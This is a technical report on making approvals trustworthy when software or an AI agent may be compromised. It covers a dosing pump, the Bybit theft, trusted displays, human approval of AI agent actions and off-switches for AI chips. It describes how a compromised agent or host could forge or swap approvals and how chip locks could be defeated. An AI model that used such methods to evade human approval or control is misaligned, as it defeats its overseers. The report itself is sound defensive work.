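Storing only a public key in the pump protects it well, but the issuer still needs the matching private key. Suppose the laboratory keeps that key in a secure element that never releases it, and an attacker takes over the issuing software. The attacker can then approve a harmful dose without touching the key:

1. The attacker asks pump 17 for a nonce, as any agent would.
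2. The attacker writes a message *m* for 400,000 microlitres from line 3, with that nonce, the next counter value, the current policy version and an expiry two minutes away.
3. The issuing software sends *m* to the secure element with the usual signing command. The element confirms that this software may use the key, and returns a valid signature.
4. The attacker presents the token. It passes the pump's checks, and the pump delivers 400 mL unless a stored total stops it.

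Hardware that authenticates whatever it receives is a signing oracle. Surapani and colleagues describe the more general "confused deputy" problem, in which an intermediary uses its authority to perform an operation that the requester may not be authorized to perform. The secure element has the authority to approve doses but no information about which doses the laboratory would allow.

The attacker loses this access once the laboratory cleans the issuer, but may try to collect tokens before then for later use, setting any expiry date, even one in 2040. The pump's nonce makes such tokens useless. A pump that relied only on counters and expiry times could keep accepting them long after the cleanup.

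### Rules inside the hardware

The secure element can refuse a harmful request only if it can interpret it. Some models can run a small program, which could accept a pump number, a supply line and a volume, reject any volume above 40 mL, and otherwise build *m* itself. The laboratory must also disable the general signing command for this key, or the attacker will use that instead.

With only that cap, an attacker could release 7.2 litres an hour by requesting one 40 mL dose after another. If the element also keeps a running total and stops approving doses at 100 mL, the attacker can get no more until somebody resets the total.

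Resetting it every day requires a trustworthy clock. Many secure elements have none and rely on the host for the time, so compromised software could send a false time to trigger a reset early. The element could instead reset only when it receives a message that a supervisor has signed on another machine.

These rules limit the damage but don't prevent it. The attacker can still approve 40 mL for the wrong experiment, or use up the allowance so that honest agents get nothing. Anyone who can replace the element's program can also remove its limits.

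### Restricting the key to approved software

Restricting the key to attested software stops an attacker who installs a different program on the issuer, but not one who takes over the approved program after it has loaded.

On an ordinary computer, the hardware may be unable to identify the program requesting an approval. Ganesan points out that most desktop operating systems cannot attest which process requested a signature. A daemon, or background service, can check whether it launched the requesting process, but this check runs in software, and an attacker with administrator rights can defeat it.

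Moving the issuer's whole policy check into a TEE removes more of the surrounding software from the approval path, but the check still depends on outside information. If the issuer looks up the permitted reagent in a database, an attacker who changes the database can obtain a harmful approval from software that works as designed.

### A second approver, a button and a display

If the laboratory's safety server must also approve, through a separate signature or threshold signing, an attacker has to compromise or deceive both machines. But if both machines check the same database, an attacker who alters it can deceive both with one false record.

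A person can be the second approver. The simplest arrangement is a button wired directly to the secure element, which makes one signature per press. Malware cannot press the button, so it cannot make thousands of tokens overnight. *The Android Platform Security Model (2023)* (2019) similarly explains that some keys require a button press so that software cannot use them in the background without consent.

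However, the button press does not show what the person meant to approve. Suppose a technician requests 40 mL and the issuer's screen displays "Press to approve 40 mL", but the compromised software sends the element a request for 400 mL. When the technician presses the button, the element signs the larger dose. The signature proves that somebody pressed the button at that moment, but it contains no evidence of what the screen displayed.

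A display that the host cannot alter closes this gap. The element builds the text from the same bytes it is about to sign, so its screen shows "Pump 17, line 3, 400 mL" whatever the issuer's screen shows. Many hardware wallets, which sign cryptocurrency payments, work this way. *SoK* (2024), a review of wallets, gives the Ledger Nano as an exception. It had no display, so its user could not verify transaction details before signing.

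A small dedicated device for confirming approvals runs little software, which gives attackers fewer openings, but its screen may be hard to read. *2FE* (2020) proposes confirming payments on a second smartphone instead, and cites mobile-banking research in which larger interfaces reduced confirmation errors. But a smartphone runs far more software, any part of which might affect what appears on the screen. The pump's approval fits on one line, so a small display should be enough.

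### How three genuine signers approved the Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit using genuine signatures from its own staff. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs the attack for the security company NCC Group. A program on the Ethereum blockchain controlled the funds and acted only on messages that at least three authorized people had signed. The signers prepared and reviewed these messages through a website run by Safe{Wallet}, a separate company.

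The attackers altered that website. Sygnia, the security company that investigated the theft, traced it to malicious code from Safe{Wallet}'s infrastructure and had found no compromise of Bybit's own systems (DL News, *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*). Sygnia also found that the attackers had apparently taken over a developer's computer (The Block, *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*). They probably planted the code on 19 February, and it activated only for certain addresses, including Bybit's (Finance Magnates, *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*), so everyone else's transactions continued to work normally.

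When a Bybit signer began what looked like a routine transfer, the code saved a copy of the genuine transaction. It then replaced the transaction's destination, data and operation type, and sent the altered version to the signer's wallet. After the wallet signed it, the code put the genuine details back beside the new signature. Rivas and colleagues infer from this that the other signers also saw the intended transfer on the website.

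The altered message made Bybit's wallet program run code from a contract that the attackers had written. It used an operation called delegatecall, which lets outside code change the wallet's own storage. The attackers had named their function "transfer", so it resembled an ordinary payment of zero tokens, but it overwrote the stored address of the wallet program's instructions. From then on the wallet ran the attackers' code, which let them withdraw the funds in later transactions.

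Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that all the signers had seen a masked interface with the correct address, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. It is less clear what their hardware wallets displayed. Rivas and colleagues show that some models would have displayed the altered fields, but with the crucial data as a long unreadable string. Other models would have asked for a signature without showing the details. The change in operation type was a warning sign, but Bybit had knowingly approved a similar delegatecall on 14 January, so even a careful signer might have dismissed it.

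Requiring three signatures offered much less protection than it appeared to, because all the signers relied on the same website and the attackers had to alter only that site.

Rivas and colleagues suggest measures that might have prevented the theft. Bybit could have used a simpler wallet program that allowed only transfers, which a hardware wallet could have displayed in plain words. An internal service could also have checked each transaction against fixed rules. The equivalent for the pump is a secure element that can approve only doses, so that pressing its button can never authorize a change to the pump's software.

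### Android Protected Confirmation

Android phones have had a feature designed for this problem, Android Protected Confirmation, since Google (2018) introduced it on the Pixel 3. One intended use was safely controlling medical devices such as insulin pumps. The feature relies on the phone's TEE, which can take control of the screen away from the rest of the system.

If the laboratory used the feature, its app would create a signing key that works only after the phone's owner has confirmed a displayed message. The issuer could verify this restriction through key attestation. To request a dose, the app would pass the TEE the issuer's nonce and the text "Dispense 40 mL from line 3 of pump 17?". The TEE would display the text, and if the owner agreed, the key could sign a record containing both the text and the nonce.

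The issuer must read the dose from the displayed text. Google's developer guide *Android Protected Confirmation* cautions that this text is the only part of the record the owner has confirmed. The record can contain extra data that never appears on the screen. If the issuer read the dose from this data, a compromised app could display 40 mL and hide 400 mL there.

The Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation implementation* requires phone makers to assume that an attacker controls the kernel, the core of the operating system. Nothing the kernel controls may drive the wire to a physical confirmation button. The confirmation dialog ignores input for at least its first second, so someone already tapping the screen has time to notice it. If the whole message does not fit on the screen, the phone must cancel the request, so an app cannot push the important part out of sight.

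Few phones and apps adopted the feature. Google only recommended that manufacturers include it, and *A Large-Scale Study on the Prevalence and Usage of TEE-based Features* (2023) observed that nobody knew how many devices supported it. Google (2023) was still promoting a pilot with the Swiss bank UBS on Pixel phones.

The Android Open Source Project has since moved to retire Android Protected Confirmation. *Deprecating the aidl for Android Protected Confirmation*, a change to Android's source code, cites high maintenance costs and low adoption. Each manufacturer had to maintain its own display software inside the TEE and could not share a common version. The suggested substitutes include keys that require the owner to authenticate, which the project accepts are less secure than a trusted display.

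The public documents are inconsistent about whether Android Protected Confirmation is deprecated. OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*, which copies another code change, removes deprecation notices from one component and calls them inadvertent. Google's developer reference page, *ConfirmationPrompt*, had no deprecation notice when Google updated it in February 2026. Developers can therefore still find the interface, but they cannot count on new phones to support it, so a manufacturer would be unwise to build a pump's approval system around it.

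### Where to check a person's approval

A person's signature is useful only if compromised software cannot skip the check on it. If the issuing software checks the technician's approval and then requests a token from the secure element, an attacker who controls that software can remove the check and request a token without it. The secure element or the pump must therefore verify the technician's signature itself.

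*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) considers a remote service that must determine whether a person approved an action when an AI agent controls that person's computer. It proves that no protocol can guarantee a correct answer if all communication passes through the computer. The agent can read any password or code the person types and send it with a different request.

The person therefore needs a separate trusted device, and the paper proves that this device must also be able to attest that it generated its own key. Without that evidence, the service might register a key that the agent controls. The paper concludes that common authentication methods, including authenticator apps and hardware wallets, do not meet these requirements.

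The Countersign prototype uses an Android phone or iPhone with an attested key. Its central logic needs about 800 lines of code on the server and 150 in each app, so the protocol is not very complicated. The design assumes that the agent does not control the phone, which is harder to ensure. A laboratory that let the same agent operate both the computer and the phone would lose the protection.

Breckenridge and colleagues also define a stronger version that covers people who find approvals tedious and try to avoid them, such as by giving the agent a password or configuring a program to accept every request. A key that never leaves the phone and requires a physical press prevents this, unless the person builds a machine to press the button. Their definition leaves out that possibility and the question of whether the person pays attention.

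### The Agent Authenticator

Requiring a person to approve every action would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent. With the Agent Authenticator, which Ganesan proposed in November 2026, a person sets limits in advance and individually approves only risky actions. A background service, separate from the agent, keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware and decides whether to use them.

The person first signs a mandate with a passkey. The mandate names the agent's key, the services the agent may use, the permitted actions and an expiry. It also lists the actions that need fresh approval. For the pump, a mandate might allow doses from lines 1 and 2 until Friday but require approval for every dose from line 3.

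The runtime launches the agent and manages its network connections. When the agent requests an action, the runtime supplies the destination address from the live connection, so the language model cannot choose a different one. This copies how web browsers protect passkeys from fake websites. If planted text sends the agent to an attacker's server, the agent has no key for that address, and a signature the attacker captures there will not work at the real service.

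Before signing, the background service checks the action against the mandate. For a risky action, it sends a summary to the person's phone. The person's passkey then signs a hash of the exact request, including the destination, the action, the counter and the receiving service's challenge. The receiving service checks this approval itself, and nobody can reuse it for another request.

The weak point is the connection between the summary and the hash. An attacker who controlled the background service could send the phone a summary for 40 mL with the hash of a request for 400 mL. The user normally wouldn't see the mismatch in the passkey prompt, which identifies the service but not the transaction. The approval app could prevent this by calculating the hash from the request it displays. *FIDO2 With Two Displays* (2022) took a related approach, using an extension that lets the phone sign the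 displayed transaction details, but the researchers had to add support for the extension themselves.

The design does not cover attackers with administrator or kernel privileges. Ganesan has not built a full implementation, measured its performance or tested whether people read the approval requests. The claim that the design would have blocked or contained five earlier incidents is a judgement based on reports of those incidents.

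### OASNT and the text on the screen

In *OASNT*, an Internet-Draft that expires in February 2027, Thallapelly (2026) tries to bind the approval to the displayed text. The draft specifies a token that a person's phone signs after displaying an action. The token contains separate hashes of the action and the text on the screen, a single-use identifier, an expiry that should be no more than two minutes away, and the phone's own assessment of whether its software is intact.

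The verifier calculates the action hash and the text hash from the action it is about to perform, and rejects the token if either differs from the hash in the token. For example, if the phone's software recorded that it had displayed 40 mL but the requested action was 400 mL, the action hash would match and the text hash would not. Thallapelly argues that without the text hash, such a mismatch would go undetected.

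A fixed rule turns the action into the displayed text, so any software that knows the action can calculate the hashes of both without displaying anything. Compromised software could show the technician 40 mL and then have the key sign both hashes for 400 mL, and the verifier would accept them. The text hash reveals that the wrong text was displayed only if the software accurately recorded what it displayed.

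Thallapelly acknowledges that the method depends on an intact display and defines three levels of assurance. The lowest relies on software alone. The middle one requires an attested hardware key, and the highest also requires the phone to attest the integrity of its display path. If a phone claims a higher level than its enrolment supports, the verifier uses the lower one. A feature like Android Protected Confirmation could justify the highest level, so its decline will make that level harder to reach on ordinary phones.

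The draft also covers facts that can change after approval. A technician might approve 40 mL because the screen shows the beaker is empty, but somebody might fill it before the pump starts. The hashes would still match, so the pump must measure the current level itself if the action depends on it.

### Commercial approval systems

In March 2026, IBM described an approval system it developed with Yubico, the maker of YubiKeys, and Auth0, which makes login software. An IBM agent proposes an action, and a policy engine decides whether the action needs human approval. If it does, Auth0's software sends the details to an authorized person through a separate channel. IBM's example is "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". For the riskiest actions, the person must also tap a YubiKey.

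IBM says the tap provides cryptographic proof of presence and the system provides "non-repudiation", clear proof that a specific, verified person authorized the action. The first claim is reasonable, but the second is too strong. A YubiKey has no screen, so the person reads the request on another device, and if an attacker controls that device, the tap may approve a different transfer. IBM does not specify whether the YubiKey's signature covers the details of the request. Even if it does, the person cannot check those details on the YubiKey.

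Other companies are introducing similar products. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* reports that Hypr's AgentPass asks a supervisor to approve sensitive actions with a passkey. Proof claims that its x401 system uses a hardware-protected key to sign evidence linking a person's verified identity to the approved terms. Both descriptions come from the companies, and the article includes no independent tests.

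| Design | What the person's key signs | What the person must trust to show the request correctly | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android Protected Confirmation | The displayed text and a nonce | The phone's TEE and display firmware | Moving towards retirement, with inconsistent documentation |
| Agent Authenticator | A hash of the exact request | The background service and the approval app | No full implementation |
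| OASNT | Hashes of the action and the text | The phone's operating system, or an attested display at the highest level | Draft |
| Yubico, Auth0 and IBM | Not specified in IBM's description | The device that shows the request | Announced by the vendors |

### What a signature proves about the person

Even with a perfect display, a signature proves only that a key signed certain bytes. The technician may have misread the volume, pressed the button out of habit or lent the device to a colleague. Thallapelly acknowledges this and forbids verifiers from treating a matching text hash as proof that the signer understood the text or gave legal consent. All the signatures in the Bybit theft were valid, although none of the signers intended to hand over the wallet.

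Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, surveyed 50 people, most of them experienced users of cryptocurrency wallets. 78% said they checked the amount when reviewing a request and 71% said they checked the recipient's address, but few looked at the expiry time or the network. Almost two-thirds mainly trusted familiar interfaces or brands.

Users may also only glance at an address when they check it. *EthClipper* (2021) describes an attack that tampers with copied wallet addresses. In it, a security representative of one wallet maker gives the opinion, based on experience rather than measurement, that most users compare only the first and last characters, or none.

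In a second study, Qin and Duan showed 30 people simulated signing screens. Forty percent said they would sign a phishing request, almost the same as the 43% who would sign an ordinary spending request. Participants rated the two as similarly risky. Forty percent also said they would sign a request for unlimited spending, even though it received the highest average risk rating of the eight tasks.

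These figures are too uncertain to predict how a laboratory technician would behave. With only 30 participants, the true share who would sign the phishing request could plausibly be from about 25% to 58%. The participants also had no money at stake, and wallet requests are much harder to understand than a volume in millilitres. But the results are strong enough to rule out assuming that human approval is a reliable check.

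A clearer display can help. Qin and Duan built a tool that translates wallet requests into plain language and highlights risks. In a test with 128 people, those who used it identified risky requests more accurately than those who used an ordinary wallet screen, and reported a lower mental workload. But if the tool runs on a compromised computer, an attacker can make it describe a harmful request as safe.

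The request should also include units. OASNT displays parameter names and values exactly as they are written in the action, so a badly designed action could appear as "volume: 40000". A technician might not notice an extra zero in a volume given in microlitres, but would probably notice "400 mL" on a pump that normally dispenses 40.

Narrower actions make approvals easier to judge and limit the harm from mistakes. A technician can check "40 mL from line 3" against the experiment's written instructions, but nobody could check permission to run arbitrary code on the pump that way. If the secure element refuses anything above 40 mL, a technician who presses the button carelessly still cannot approve 400 mL.

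Reducing the number of requests gives people more time for each one. Suppose the pump makes 100 doses a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious. A technician who had to review every dose would see a malicious request about once every 100 days. At ten seconds each, the reviews would take about 17 minutes a day, and most people would soon stop reading the requests. If fixed rules handled routine doses and left three unusual ones a day, the technician could check each against the experiment's instructions.

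If doses below 10 mL need no approval, however, compromised software can repeatedly request 9 mL. The secure element must therefore count automatic doses towards its 100 mL total, and the laboratory should set that total at an amount it could tolerate losing to unapproved doses.

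## Placing the check in front of the machine

A secure element that rejects a request for 400 mL protects the reagent only if the motor cannot run without an approval. Suppose a well-protected chip in pump 17 checks each token and returns "match" or "no match" to the pump's main software, which switches on the motor after a match. An attacker who controls the software can ignore the result or never send the chip a token. The reagent then reaches the beaker even though the key is still secret and the cryptography works. Stronger keys and longer tags do not help, because the wiring lets the software run the motor without the chip's approval.

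### Three ways to wire the pump

In the cheapest design, the host computer both checks the token and drives the motor. This still stops a manipulated agent or a network attacker, but not someone who has taken over the host.

A separate controller can do both jobs instead. Only this controller is wired to the motor, and the host just passes messages to it. A compromised host can withhold tokens or resend old ones, but it cannot start the motor. The controller runs no web page or logging program, so its code is short enough to examine thoroughly. However, that code must include everything needed to drive the motor, such as the calibration table and valve timing, so each improvement to the pump changes code the laboratory has to trust.

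The third option leaves the host in charge of the motor but runs the motor's power through a switch that only the verifying chip can close. The chip needs no motor program, and a manufacturer could add it to an existing pump by cutting one wire. But the host still controls the motor while the switch is closed. If the chip supplied power for 20 seconds to deliver 40 mL at 2 mL a second, a compromised host could double the speed and deliver 80 mL. It could also turn the valve to another supply line. The chip therefore needs its own flow sensor and control of the valve, which makes it nearly as complex as a separate controller.

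| Design | What a compromised host can do without a token | What it can do with a token for 40 mL from line 3 | What has to work correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host checks and drives | Dispense anything | Dispense anything | All the host's software |
| Separate controller checks and drives | Only block doses | Dispense up to 40 mL from line 3 | The controller's token check and motor program |
| Check closes the motor's circuit | Only block doses | Run the motor at any speed, from any line, until the switch opens | The token check, the switch and whatever tells it to open |

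A power switch should also stay open unless the chip holds it closed, so that a crash or power cut stops the motor. The contacts of a relay, an electrically operated switch, can weld together, so a careful designer puts two relays in series and tests before each dose that both can open. The designer must also look for other ways to run the motor, such as through a service connector or a button for manually filling the tubing. A separate controller is the better choice for this pump, because the pump's motor program is simple and the chip would need most of the same parts anyway.

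### A gate in front of an accelerator

In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built a separate controller of this kind for a device that combines an ordinary processor with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits a designer can configure after manufacture. The FPGA contains an accelerator that multiplies matrices for a small language model. Normally, the processor starts a job by writing 12 values to the accelerator's registers, including the data addresses and matrix sizes and ending with a start bit. The accelerator runs whatever job the registers describe.

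WADJET puts a gate on the only path from the processor to those registers. An authority on another circuit board encrypts and authenticates the complete list of 12 writes together with a sequence number. The gate then works as follows:

1. It receives the encrypted job in a holding buffer.
2. It decrypts the job into a second buffer, which has no access to the accelerator until the tag has passed.
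3. It checks that the sequence number is higher than the last one it accepted, and saves the new number.
4. It writes the 12 values to the accelerator itself, with the start bit last.

Checking the whole job matters because parts of different approved jobs can be combined into a job that nobody approved. In a software model, El-Hadedy combined the first writes of one approved job with the remaining writes of another. When each write had its own tag, the accelerator started with an unapproved configuration in 8,000 of 11,000 attempts. In the other 3,000, the mixture happened to match an approved job. A gate that checked the whole job released none of the mixtures. A pump that authenticated the supply line and the volume separately would have the same weakness, since an attacker could combine the reagent's supply line from one approval with a large volume approved for buffer solution in another.

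On real hardware, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 altered or repeated ones. A formal proof provides stronger evidence because it covers every possible input. It shows that the gate never writes to the accelerator unless the cipher circuit has reported a valid tag, but it does not check the cipher circuit itself.

The gate adds about 10 microseconds to the start of a job. The two kinds of job typically ran for 0.72 and 2.09 milliseconds, so the delay is at most about 1.4% of the running time. This figure excludes the time the authority takes to prepare and send each job, which El-Hadedy did not measure and which could be much longer over a network.

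The gate fixes which addresses the accelerator uses but does not protect the data stored there, just as checking the pump's token does not detect that someone has filled the bottle with the wrong solvent. The design also does not cover physical attacks, and it assumes that untrusted software cannot reset or reconfigure the FPGA, because a reset erases the key and the record of used numbers.

### A roadside check that its own computer could ignore

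*Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) studied an emergency vehicle that asks a traffic signal for right of way. A driving simulator supplied the vehicle and the junction, but the vehicle's unit was a real ESP32, a cheap microcontroller, which sent its hardware address and a hash of its firmware. The roadside unit was a Linux computer with a TPM. Keylime software checked every two seconds that protected files on this computer had not changed.

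| Test case | Result | How the researchers obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Registered vehicle unit, unmodified roadside computer | Permitted | Ran it on the hardware |
| Unregistered vehicle unit | Refused | Ran it on the hardware |
| Registered vehicle unit, modified file on the roadside computer | Refused | Ran it on the hardware |
| Valid evidence that is too old | Refused under the proposed rule | Calculated it from the settings |

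Over 50 trials, a decision took 422.8 milliseconds on average and 624.2 at most. A vehicle 20 metres away at 110 km/h arrives in 654.5 milliseconds, so even the slowest decision came in time. When the researchers flooded the network in seven further trials, the average rose to 538.7 milliseconds and the slowest decision took 656.2, just missing that deadline. A real system would have less time to decide, because the signal also needs time to clear the junction.

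The age of the evidence mattered as much as the speed of the answer. Nikou and colleagues refuse a request if, at the moment of decision, the last successful check of the roadside computer is older than the time the vehicle had left when it made the request. The vehicle must therefore ask from at least this distance:

distance = speed × (age of evidence at the request + time to decide)

The decision took no more than 0.56 seconds in 95% of trials, and a vehicle moving at 110 km/h travels 17 metres in that time. If the evidence is already two seconds old when the decision begins, the vehicle travels 78 metres between the collection of the evidence and the decision. Keylime's settings allowed up to ten seconds between checks, which would raise the distance to as much as 323 metres.

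In the test with the modified file, the TPM evidence, the program that judged it and the program that sent the signal's command were all on the same computer. Nikou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who took over this computer could suppress the bad verdict before it affected the decision. They changed a file but left the decision program intact, so the test shows that the system can detect a modification, but not that it can enforce a refusal against such an attacker.

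Nikou and colleagues suggest two changes, neither of which they tested. The verifier could move to another computer, or the signal controller could obtain the verdict independently and refuse to act without it. Moving the verifier protects the verdict, but a compromised roadside unit could still turn the signal green if the controller accepted its commands without checking the verdict itself. The controller should therefore require the verdict even if the verifier is moved.

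### Permissive action links

The best-known public example of an authorization check inside the controlled device is the permissive action link, a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO because officials feared that someone with access to a weapon might use it without the president's approval. The locks were meant to work even if someone got past the guards and took a weapon. Public histories describe early mechanical combination locks and later electronic versions that interrupt the arming circuit and lock up after too many wrong codes.

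The code is more like a password than like the pump's token, since anyone who learns it can use it until somebody changes it. Such locks also depend on the people who manage the codes. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed in 2004 that the Air Force had kept a related code for Minuteman missiles set to all zeros for years. The Air Force has denied this.

### Petrie's embedded off-switch

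Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a similar lock for the chips that train and run AI models. The aim is to make stolen or smuggled chips useless without continuing approval from an authorizer, such as a regulator or a group of countries. An "off" message might never reach a chip in a shielded building, so the chip instead stops unless it keeps receiving licences. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, which work independently:

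1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and the part of the chip it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce, which the chip's owner sends to the authorizer.
3. The authorizer signs a licence for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built permanently into the circuit. If it is valid, the block adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
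5. The block subtracts one from the allowance for each operation it performs.
6. At zero, it stops until it receives another licence.

For example, a block that performed a billion operations a second would need an allowance of about 43 trillion to run for 12 hours.

The block controls a power switch and also performs a small task that the chip needs, such as sending data packets left or right according to their address. An attacker who cut out the block would lose that function too. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual disadvantage of defenders, because the attacker has to defeat thousands of separate circuits without damaging the chip.

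This proposal has no prototype, so its transistor counts are estimates. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 per block. Ten thousand blocks would then need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

Petrie describes this as about 0.5% of the chip's area, but the calculation counts transistors. The share of transistors equals the share of area only if these transistors take up an average amount of space. Large chips contain a lot of memory, which packs transistors more tightly than logic does, so the blocks would probably need a larger share of the area. The estimate also leaves out the wiring that carries nonces and licences. Even if the true figure were several times higher, area alone would not rule out the design.

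Another calculation contains an error. Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences per block per day for five years. This gives 3.65 trillion licences, not the 36 trillion in the paper, which would fit 10,000 blocks per chip. The error does not affect the conclusion, because repeated nonces are implausible with either total.

The paper does not discuss the load that so many licences would put on the authorizer. With 1,000 blocks per chip, the authorizer would have to sign two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. With 10,000 blocks, it would be 230,000 a second. A data-centre HSM makes thousands of signatures a second, so the authorizer would need many HSMs and would have to protect the signing key in each one. The nonces would also take up more space than Petrie's estimate of about 10 kB per chip, since 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes come to 160 kB.

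Petrie suggests including some blocks that use no cryptography, in case someone breaks the signature scheme. Each would store 10,000 secret bits, and a licence would have to contain the 50 bits that the nonce selected. After five years, earlier licences would have revealed at most half the secret. Petrie assumes that an attacker would then have to guess 25 bits, which would take about a year at one guess a second.

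That estimate is too high for an attacker who can keep requesting new nonces, because some nonces select more of the bits the attacker already knows. An attacker who knows half the secret has a 3/4 chance of getting each selected bit right. The chance of getting all 50 right is (3/4)⁵⁰, about 1 in 1.8 million, so an attack on one block would take about three weeks on average. Designers could fix this by storing more bits or requiring more of them in each licence.

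### Licences in firmware and interlocks on the data path

New chips take years to design, so Petrie (2024) proposed in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that a firmware update add licences to existing chips. Each licence is for one chip and contains a licence number and the number of clock cycles it allows. The firmware checks the regulator's signature, confirms that the licence number is higher than any it has used, and records that number before it starts counting cycles. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

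The record of used numbers must be kept in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Petrie suggests using spare fuses in the chip, which software can blow but never restore, though a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. If each licence used one fuse, 100 fuses would last less than two years with weekly licences and about eight years with monthly ones, but longer licences give a thief more time to use the chip. Alternatively, the chip could send a fresh random request each time it starts.

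Owners could also save numbered licences to use after regulators stop issuing them. A nonce stops owners from saving licences for later sessions, but Petrie's rules for the embedded blocks set no maximum allowance, so an owner could load several licences into a running chip unless the authorizer limited how many it issued.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a broader check, an "interlock" on the only path by which data and instructions enter an AI accelerator. The interlock can read this traffic, so it could enforce rules about the work itself, such as which chips may take part in a training run. A secure enclosure would protect the interlock. If someone broke in, the enclosure could destroy the accelerator, for example by discharging capacitors into it.

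| | Firmware licence | Embedded blocks | Interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the check runs | The chip's existing firmware | Thousands of circuits inside a new chip | A component on the path into the accelerator |
| What it can limit | Clock cycles | Operations in each block | The amount and type of work, and links to other chips |
| Main weakness | One check, which a physical attack may skip | A shared design flaw or stolen signing key affects every block that relies on it | It must keep up with the data and needs physical protection |
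| Estimated time before use | About a year for existing chips | Several years, because it needs new chips | Possibly sooner as an add-on, but about 4 to 8 years to replace older chips if built in |

The computing power an interlock needs depends on where it is placed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting traffic would use computing power equal to about 0.5% of an H100's for the ordinary network connection, 3% for the fast links between chips and 11% for the chip's main memory. An interlock on the network card therefore needs less computing power and is easier to add, but it cannot monitor traffic between chips that doesn't pass through the card.

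### What has been built and what lawmakers have proposed

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites Intel On Demand, which already requires customers to buy licences to unlock some chip functions. This shows that a large manufacturer can issue and manage such licences, but a government trying to unlock thousands of AI chips would be a much stronger opponent than a customer trying to avoid a licence fee. WADJET is closer to Petrie's aim because its gate controls each job, although El-Hadedy tested it on a small FPGA and excluded physical attacks.

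In the United States, lawmakers have focused on finding chips rather than switching them off. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. A regulator could use this to detect smuggling, but a smuggled chip would continue to work.

### Cost, abuse and physical attack

The main drawbacks of the blocks are probably design difficulty and the risk of failure, rather than the chip area they take up. Chip designers would have to fit them into circuits with tight timing limits, and a faulty block could stop a chip that its owner is entitled to use. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1% of chips would contain a failed block. Petrie replies that designers already manage similar risks with a chip's many other components. This reply is reasonable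 for random faults, but the same design error in every block could disable all the chips at once.

The power to switch off chips could also be misused. Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that kill switches would be an invitation to hackers and hostile governments. An attacker who stole the signing key could approve any chip, and one who destroyed every copy of the key could eventually stop all the chips. Petrie proposes secure backups, different keys for different batches of chips, and a requirement that several independent parties approve each licence.

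Shared approval helps against theft, but it is difficult to choose how many members must sign. If all five members of a group must sign, a thief needs five keys, but any one member can shut down every chip by refusing. If three of the five can approve, a thief needs only three keys, but blocking a licence takes three refusals. No threshold protects an owner if enough members agree to withhold approval for political reasons. That protection has to come from law and from limits on what the authorizer may consider, and an owner in another country may have little reason to trust either.

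As with the pump, the owner may be the attacker. Firmware licences offer limited protection, since a voltage fault can make some chips accept unauthorized firmware at startup. The embedded blocks would make such an attack harder by requiring thousands of successful faults. Petrie suggests varying the timing of their checks so that one disturbance cannot defeat them all. An attacker could also edit the circuits with a focused ion beam, but would have to repeat this delicate work throughout each chip.

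These arguments make large-scale unlocking look expensive, but nobody has tested them on a real chip with these blocks. An attacker might find a fault that affects every block through their shared power supply, or a route through the chip that avoids the blocks. Petrie and Aarne think nation-states can probably defeat even the best secure enclosures, and say the cost per device is hard to estimate. For now, the case for such a switch is strongest against thieves and smugglers who need thousands of working chips and cannot spend months on each one.

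### When stopping is dangerous

An off-switch stops a machine that lacks permission, but whether stopping is safe depends on the job as well as the machine. Stopping the pump is usually safe, because the reagent stays in the bottle and the worst result is a spoiled experiment. If the same pump were supplying coolant to a reaction that generates heat, stopping it could cause an explosion.

The problem is more obvious in a moving vehicle. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² from 110 km/h takes about five seconds and 78 metres to stop. If the car cut its motor and steering as soon as a token expired, it could leave the road, and a drone that cut its motors would fall. Even a controlled stop might leave the car stationary in a fast lane.

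To choose a fallback action, engineers consider what would happen in each situation if tokens stopped arriving. They look for the least harmful action the machine can complete with its own sensors, power and stored instructions, since the network may stay down. A car might pull onto the hard shoulder, and a drone might return to its starting point or land nearby. The best choice can change during a journey, because landing is a poor option over water and many tunnels have no hard shoulder.

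It also helps to require permission before the machine starts an action it can't safely interrupt. A car could request a token to cross a junction while it still has room to brake. If the response takes 0.56 seconds, a car at 110 km/h travels 17 metres while it waits, so it should send the request at least 95 metres before the junction. Once it has entered, it should finish crossing even if the token expires, because stopping in the middle would be worse. Similarly, the pump can finish a 40 mL dose it has begun if a partial dose would be hazardous.

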